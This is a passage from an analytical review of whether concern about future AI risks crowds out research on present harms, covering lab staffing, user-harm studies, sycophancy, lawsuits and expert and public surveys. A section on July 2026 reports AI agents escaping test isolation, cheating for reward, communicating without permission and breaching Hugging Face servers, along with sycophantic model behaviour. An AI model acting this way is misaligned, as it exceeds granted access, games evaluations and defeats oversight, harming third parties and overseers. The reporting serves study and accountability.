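Until May 2024, OpenAI also gave departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet. Kahn reported that they had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. But departing staff who feared losing most of their savings could not have known whether OpenAI would enforce the provision, so their silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

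Departures are also hard to interpret when the size of the team is unknown. Wired found at least two departures from OpenAI's economics team, which would be alarming if the team had five people but not if it had fifty. When a team is closed, it is hard to tell how much work stopped, since reassigned staff may continue it. Outsiders sometimes cannot even establish whether a team exists, as in the August 2026 argument over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team.

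Case reports are especially likely to miss research that never began. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team made headlines because the company had announced the team with a large promise. If a lab never hires anyone to study emotional dependence, there is no resignation or closure for reporters to cover. A list of known cases will therefore tend to exaggerate the losses of future-risk research and miss some of the neglect of present harms.

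### Commercial pressure on both kinds of research

One explanation for these cases is that a company under pressure to sell products squeezes all research that doesn't help sales. Future-risk and present-harm research would then decline together, with neither losing resources to the other. OpenAI's record fits this explanation fairly well. Leike blamed the company's focus on products for the neglect of his work on superintelligence, and a year later Cunningham complained that public relations was shaping research on jobs.

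Brundage's essay helps explain why both would suffer. He argued that companies cut corners on preventing biased and false outputs, as well as catastrophes, because each suspects its competitors of doing the same. Commercial incentives encourage some safety work, but he did not expect them to be enough for risks that are ambiguous, new or widely spread, or for unlikely disasters. Those categories include both slow social harms and distant catastrophes.

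The same pressure also affects research unrelated to safety. According to The Decoder, Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, left the company to pursue risky fundamental research that he thought was no longer possible there. A Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 were suddenly asked to build products. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines in recent months, which would give managers a strong reason to move people onto it. But only some of the AlphaFold scientists whom DeepMind reassigned went to Gemini, while others went to genomics or nuclear fusion.

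Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since it faces the same competition and says it has expanded research on both future risks and present effects. But Field thought the Societal Impacts team had contributed perhaps more than any other to the company's reputation for safety, which has commercial value. The explanation is weak because almost nothing a lab does could prove it wrong if cutting research and expanding it can both count as commercial behaviour.

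Pressure on safety work may also change its subject without ending it. In a July 2025 account of his time at OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen wrote that many people there worked on safety, but that he saw more attention to practical risks than to theoretical ones such as an intelligence explosion. He counted biological weapons among the practical risks, along with hate speech, self-harm and political bias. This is one person's impression, and it runs counter to the distraction argument, because speculative research on the future seems to have given way to work on problems more clearly connected to products.

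One kind of research can displace the other even when both shrink. Suppose a lab gives 100 chips to future-risk research and 50 to present-harm research, then takes 60 of them for a product launch. An equal percentage cut would leave 60 and 30. If managers instead leave 80 and 10, commercial pressure caused the overall loss, but present-harm research also lost 20 more chips than it would have under an equal cut, and future-risk research kept them. Detecting this would require both budgets from before and after the cut, which none of these insiders or reporters has published.

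## What records of deployed systems show: harms to users and the agent incidents of 2026

People who have worked at a lab can describe which projects lost computing chips, but few can tell outsiders how a released model affected its users. Evidence of those effects comes from conversation logs, trials in which volunteers use a chatbot for several weeks, and reports companies write after something goes wrong. Logs cover millions of people but usually don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Trials can also measure how lonely people feel and how often they see friends, though only in a small group over a short time. Incident reports can trace a single failure in detail, but the company responsible often writes them.

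Logs contain illnesses, debts and quarrels, so labs need a way to study them without staff reading them. Anthropic uses Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on.
2. Claude answers the question for every conversation in a random sample.
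3. The software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group.
4. The software drops any group with too few users or conversations.
5. The researcher sees the descriptions and the percentages, but never the conversations.

This protects users but makes the results somewhat less accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's mistakes are hard to catch, because no one can read the conversations behind a category. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in all of them.

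### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many people show signs of serious trouble while using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 and its predecessor on conversations it had chosen because models tend to handle them badly.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
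|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users on the same date. At 0.15% of users, about 1.2 million people a week were having conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

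That number could be well off in either direction. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares this to screening for a rare disease. Suppose 100 people in a million have the disease, and a test catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy. It will flag about 1,000 healthy people, so more than nine in ten positive results will be wrong. OpenAI's announcement included no error rate for its system, so readers can't estimate how many of its flags are wrong. The system will also miss people who never mention their distress to a chatbot.

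The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. To find out whether the chatbot makes their condition worse, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who don't use one.

The test scores are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI had long included suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests, and the earlier GPT-5 already gave acceptable answers on those topics 77% of the time. It did much worse on psychosis and emotional attachment, which OpenAI added to the standard tests only with this announcement. The tests may differ in difficulty, but we would expect this pattern if a lab improves what it routinely measures.

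OpenAI defined what counted as an acceptable answer and reported the improvement itself, though more than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Psychiatrists and psychologists found that the new model gave 39–52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another on what ChatGPT should have said only 71–77% of the time.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT and loneliness

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had already tried to measure effects on users directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

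At the end, people who had used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, after adjusting for time spent. The differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent.

The result most obviously relevant to product design is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent, so the data can't show whether heavy use caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result.

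The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the groups over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. In an earlier experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after a week of daily chatbot sessions, but loneliness also fell in the control group. Loneliness was still lower among chatbot users on most days, so a short-term benefit is plausible. That benefit is compatible with possible harm from months of heavy use, which neither study tested.

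Participants in the longer trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The people clinicians worry about may talk to a chatbot for hours.

The trial was better protected against selective reporting than most company research. Its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the researchers registered their questions in advance and had approval from an ethics board. They paid each participant $100, or about $98,000 for the 981 people in the final analysis. A longer trial with a proper comparison group would be cheap for a company that spends heavily on chips, but a model could be obsolete before a year-long study of it ended.

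### Disempowerment in real conversations

Anthropic used its logs to study a less familiar harm, situational disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Someone who lets Claude write every message to a partner, and later feels that the messages were not sincere, would be acting against their values.

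Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest from none to severe.

The most common severe problem was a conversation that could distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and 5% for health and wellness, but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average across all conversations therefore greatly understates the risk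 to people who ask for personal advice.

Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to complain. However, the ratings could also contain false alarms. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of those given by human raters, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

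The study's summaries describe one group of conversations in which Claude repeatedly confirmed that users were the targets of elaborate conspiracies. These summaries need more caution than the percentages, because Anthropic later warned outside researchers that the descriptions its tool generates sometimes assume the worst and overstate safety problems.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They also became more common in the set between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who submitted ratings could explain the rise.

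*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, starts from a present harm and connects it to a future one, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over their roles. If people already hand personal decisions to a chatbot, teams of people and AI may come to make choices that the people in them don't really endorse. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, where evidence from real use is rare.

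### The flattering update that release tests missed

OpenAI had run into trouble with popular but risky answers months earlier. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

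Sycophancy was not surprising, since *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already examined whether human feedback contributes to it. The paper used records of which of two answers people preferred, and found that an answer's agreement with a person's beliefs helped predict whether that person would choose it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model update came to be released. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

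The release process then failed in several places. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were favourable. It had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not include their work.

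At that time, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI also checked its most advanced models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. This supports the criticism that a lab can prepare carefully for rare disasters and miss an ordinary harm to its own customers. But OpenAI could have run both weapons and sycophancy tests, since a sycophancy test needs little more than a set of prompts and a way of scoring the answers. Its tests for deception and false statements, which also matter for future risks, seldom blocked a release either.

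OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the process and to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch. It also acknowledged that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

Researchers have since refined the explanation that human feedback causes flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) examined three collections of human choices, accounting for whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more agreeable on average, but there were many ties, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A lab that penalised all agreement might therefore train a chatbot to contradict users who are correct. A better research question is when models agree with users who are wrong.

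### Lawsuits over self-harm and the tests that followed

Some harms reached the courts before labs published much about them. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits alleging that Character.ai designed its chatbots to be addictive and that the chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. An allegation doesn't establish that a chatbot caused an injury, but Strauss and colleagues argue that such cases are a useful guide to what researchers should study first. They also criticize the industry's response, noting that Meta afterwards allowed its bots to engage in more explicit romantic role-play.

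OpenAI expanded its research on the subject during 2025. In a post about users in crisis, it said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations and studying how to carry them from one conversation to the next, because someone might mention suicide in one chat and ask a seemingly harmless question in another. The company had also found that its filters sometimes let dangerous content through because they rated it as less severe than it was.

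By October, OpenAI had built a test of long, difficult conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on it. It published these results well after GPT-5's launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) notes that the original card had said only that better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress were in progress. People in distress who used the model in its first weeks therefore relied on safeguards that OpenAI was still learning to measure.

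It is unclear how much of this work the lawsuits caused. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update had already drawn attention to emotional reliance, and the trial with MIT had begun even earlier. Still, the sequence is the reverse of that in biological weapons research, where labs develop tests before anyone has been harmed.

### The agent incidents of July 2026

Until 2026, research on agents that escape human control mostly dealt with future risks. In July of that year, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private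 code repositories.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to pass the tests and looked for answers elsewhere. Most were instances of a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI identified four problems: cheating for reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Some agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part.

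Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside company's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

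These incidents are hard to classify as pre-release or post-release harms. They happened in tests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, but they damaged companies that had nothing to do with the testing. A policy that covers only what a model does after release would not have applied to them. OpenAI said the intrusion didn't affect its customers' data or its products, so this was also a present harm to people who weren't users.

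### What the labs paused and whom they moved

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it planned to release (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment, and said it would move safety and alignment projects into its more secure computing environments first. This was a rare case in which outsiders could see a lab put safety research ahead of other work when it was short of facilities.

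Anthropic paused some training environments while it added monitoring and strengthened their isolation. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned researchers who normally train new models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. But Fortune (2026) reports that the engineers began moving in April, so the July disclosures can't have been the original reason for the move.

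The labs also changed what they study. OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and to stay within their permissions over long tasks. It now scores how an agent carries out a task as well as whether it succeeds. Anthropic has added a pre-release test with no legitimate solution, to find out whether a model will exceed its permitted limits rather than give up.

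These changes give little support to the distraction argument. Anthropic's extra staff came from products and model training, and neither company reported taking anyone from research on loneliness or bias, though they might well not announce a small transfer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and co-authored the loneliness trial. If the company doesn't replace people like them, its research on users could shrink even if no one decides to cut it.

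### Whether earlier research helped

The general problem was at least ten years old. Amodei and colleagues had described reward hacking in 2016, using their example of a cleaning robot, and OpenAI pointed to an old experiment in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. During training that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat. They sometimes received rewards for it, which can make the behaviour more likely.

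Researchers had also developed a promising safeguard, systems that monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI used such systems on many of its advanced training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. The company says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

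OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, and a system adjusted to recognise these particular failures should do well on them. That finding therefore doesn't show what the monitors available in early July would have caught, or how well the new ones would detect a different kind of failure.

Safeguards built for customers might have helped too. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI had left these protections off to measure what its models could do. That is a legitimate reason to weaken a model's refusals, but weaker refusals make isolation and monitoring more important.

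People also missed warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Better alignment research alone would not have got the team's earlier observation to them.

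METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page outside analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The evidence for the missed warnings of May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

Anthropic's experience was less encouraging for research before release. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it says the most worrying behaviours are still hard to find in such tests. Multi-agent safety was another weak point. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers on it in their count of three labs' research, and OpenAI now believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together.

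The lead-time argument assumes that a lab will use a safeguard once it has one. OpenAI had relevant research before both the sycophantic update and the intrusion, but had not applied it where the failures occurred, and a larger research budget might not have changed that.

### Who can study the logs

Because only the companies hold full records of how people use their models, Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access in tiers:

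- **Academics**, once verified, could study limited samples.
- **Accredited auditors** could see more under confidentiality agreements.
- **Regulators** could demand records by legal order.

For high-risk uses, a company would supply privacy-protected event logs, traces of how the system operated, and details of the model version and its known limitations. With these, an outside researcher could have compared ChatGPT's answers before and after 24 April 2025 and traced the change to the update. Strauss and colleagues think existing monitoring software would keep the technical effort small.

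Companies could object that their logs might become evidence against them. Strauss and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours, which would protect companies that share data and researchers who study it. They compare this to the rules for banks, which must report suspicious transactions but can't be sued for reports made in good faith. The comparison is imperfect, because banks' reports are confidential and research is useful mainly if people can read it. The protection would also need careful limits. If it covered the harm itself, an injured user might lose the right to compensation, but if it covered only the sharing of data, the user could still use that data to sue the company.

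Privacy is the other objection, and Anthropic tested it in a 2026 pilot. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations and received only the grouped results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no say over unfavourable conclusions. It withheld or edited 1.8–3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards.

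Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will make rare harms harder to study. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a problem that affects one in 100,000 would appear only two or three times, and the software would probably discard those conversations.

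The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. Oxford's early results linked Claude's warmth to more positive users, but couldn't show which caused the other. METR's early results suggested that newer models save programmers more time. None of the three studies was designed to count people Claude had harmed. In early December 2026, Anthropic's page still listed the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished.

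The pilot was slow and expensive, and Anthropic paid for the analysis and chose partners it already knew. Each study received a fresh random sample, so no one could follow the same person over time. This is good for privacy, but it rules out the most useful study of emotional dependence, which would track users for months. The pilot also did not cover business customers, so an outside researcher who wanted to know whether companies use Claude to rank job applicants, and whether it treats them fairly, would still have no records to examine.

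## Experiments and surveys on whether one concern displaces the other

Part of the distraction argument is that people who worry about catastrophe pay less attention to present harms. Records of what happened to users of deployed systems can't show whether this is true, but experiments can test it directly. Researchers show some people warnings of catastrophe, show others nothing, and compare how seriously the two groups take present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

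### What participants read and how they answered

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, and a control group read nothing. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about present harms, and the third's were about the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

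Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways:

- **Capability:** how likely they thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant it would be if it happened.

The February experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi realised that its wording might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in May and used all three questions in June. The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines.

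| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability, present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
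| Capability, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the adjusted values set a stricter standard.

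The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only one of the seven results for present harms suggests that they distracted people from those harms. In May, people who had read about existential risks thought present harms would matter less if they happened. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, though it was larger than most of the other effects in the table. In the larger June experiment, there was a small rise instead. Its P value implies that the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. By the same calculation, a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely in the June ratings of capability and likelihood for present harms.

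In June, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the two kinds of harm would have about the same impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

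### What the experiments leave open

The experiments are evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes bias or misinformation seem trivial. But they covered only a few minutes and five headlines, and years of such coverage could have a different effect.

The control group also makes displacement harder to detect. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may leave out one about biased hiring software, which would have raised readers' concern about bias. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about bias, and ask both groups how concerned they are about bias.

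A bigger limit is that participants could rate one concern higher without rating the other lower, whereas a lab has a fixed number of researchers to divide between them. Even if every manager reacted as these participants did, research on present harms could still lose staff. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly treat the result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open what happens to public agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

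### Attention and money after the warnings of 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher checked public records for signs that existential risk was crowding out present harms. The open letter, Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement had brought existential risk into the news that spring. If displacement was occurring, some of the indicators below should have fallen.

| Indicator | What the researcher found | Why it is weak evidence |
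|---|---|---|
| Government policy | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses | It might have done more about them without the warnings |
| Google searches | Interest in most AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose | ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally |
| Twitter followers | Ethics researchers gained followers at least as fast as before | A public quarrel can bring followers to both sides |
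| Foundation grants | The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after $570,000 over five years in 2021 | The foundation may have planned the grant before the spring |
| Environmental problems | Air pollution's share of deaths had fallen over three decades, despite the attention to climate change | It might have fallen faster otherwise |

At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, however, existential risk did seem to draw attention away from present harms. Three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with present harms.

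The researcher also used search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics. Only four estimates were clearly different from zero. As interest in existential risk grew, searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. All four effects were modest, and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

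These estimates assume that nothing apart from general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. That assumption would fail if a scientist discussed extinction and bias together in a popular interview. Searches for both would rise, and it would look as if interest in existential risk had increased interest in bias. The researcher, who worked closer to the existential-risk side of the debate, accepted that the model was inaccurate and called each kind of evidence weak.

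Nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without the warnings about future risks. Grants for work on present harms could have grown and still been smaller than they would have been without those warnings. Similarly, the share of ethics papers at conferences held steady, but it might otherwise have risen.

Existential risk may also have taken up less of the news than its critics suppose. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that it made up about 3.5% of the AI risks in news coverage around the world, though a few front-page stories could still have influenced politicians more than that figure suggests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. If they are right,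 displacement is unlikely to happen through public opinion, and would more plausibly happen among officials, funders and company managers.

### A ranking of technical research

Expert opinion probably has more influence on those people than public opinion does. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate technical work on making AI reliable and secure, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits. From a list of 105 research areas, they rated those they knew about, using a scale from 1 to 5 to show how far they agreed with two statements:

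- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
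|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

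The ranking could easily change because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped to sixth. The broader pattern is more reliable. Eight of the ten highest-ranked areas were about anticipating dangerous abilities, and research on groups of interacting agents also scored well, more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

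But this is not evidence that experts prefer future risks to present harms. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out research on social factors, so respondents could not rate a year-long study of emotional dependence. The definition of importance also favours disasters over harms that are serious for each person but hard to add up. Most respondents were recruited because they had published in the listed areas, so many may have been rating their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may underrepresent views on privacy and fairness.

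### Present and future risks on one list

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered present and future risks together. In three rounds between September and November 2025, they rated 24 risks, from discrimination to misaligned AI, on the harm each might do by 2030. After each round, they saw the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own ratings.

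The surveyed experts gave dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks the same expected severity without new safeguards, 3.49 out of 5. They gave false information, a present harm, 3.44. They put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. A lab would therefore treat these two risks almost equally if it ranked them by average severity, but would put dangerous capabilities well ahead if it looked only at the worst outcomes.

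The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and no risk received a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8%, followed by concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI, the category closest to emotional dependence, ranked eighth on this list but 20th for severity. The study suggests that the experts may have been considering something the severity scale missed, or that some risks outside their own field were more prominent in their minds.

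The experts gave general-purpose AI developers high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, which makes it harder for a lab to argue that most present harms are someone else's responsibility. However, experts who volunteered for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each rated severity only for risks they knew well.

Surveys of AI researchers in general rarely list both kinds of risk together. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. This estimate shows that many of them take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show what they would give up to reduce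 it. Researchers at the leading labs were probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less at those venues.

A much smaller survey came closer to asking researchers to choose between the two concerns. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most expected the main dangers to come from how people use AI and how it affects society, but nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

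Survey results depend on who answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about this research may have made the others more concerned, or experts who were already concerned may have chosen to read about it.

### How the public's priorities compare

In 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues asked AI experts and American adults the same questions for *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025). The table shows how many were extremely or very concerned.

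| Concern | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |

Experts and the public differ most over jobs and relationships. The difference over relationships matters for labs because emotional dependence is one of the harms they have the least evidence about. Most Americans worry about something close to it. Experts worry less, and their views are more likely to reach a lab's research managers. In a later survey, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), about half of US adults expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

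McClain and colleagues reported no figure for extinction, so their results can't show where the public would rank it. Polls that use the wording of the 2023 extinction statement find considerable support. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites one from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and another from 2024 in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. But the statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with bias or job losses, so someone could agree with it and still want a lab to deal with biased hiring advice first.

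### How to test for displacement inside a lab

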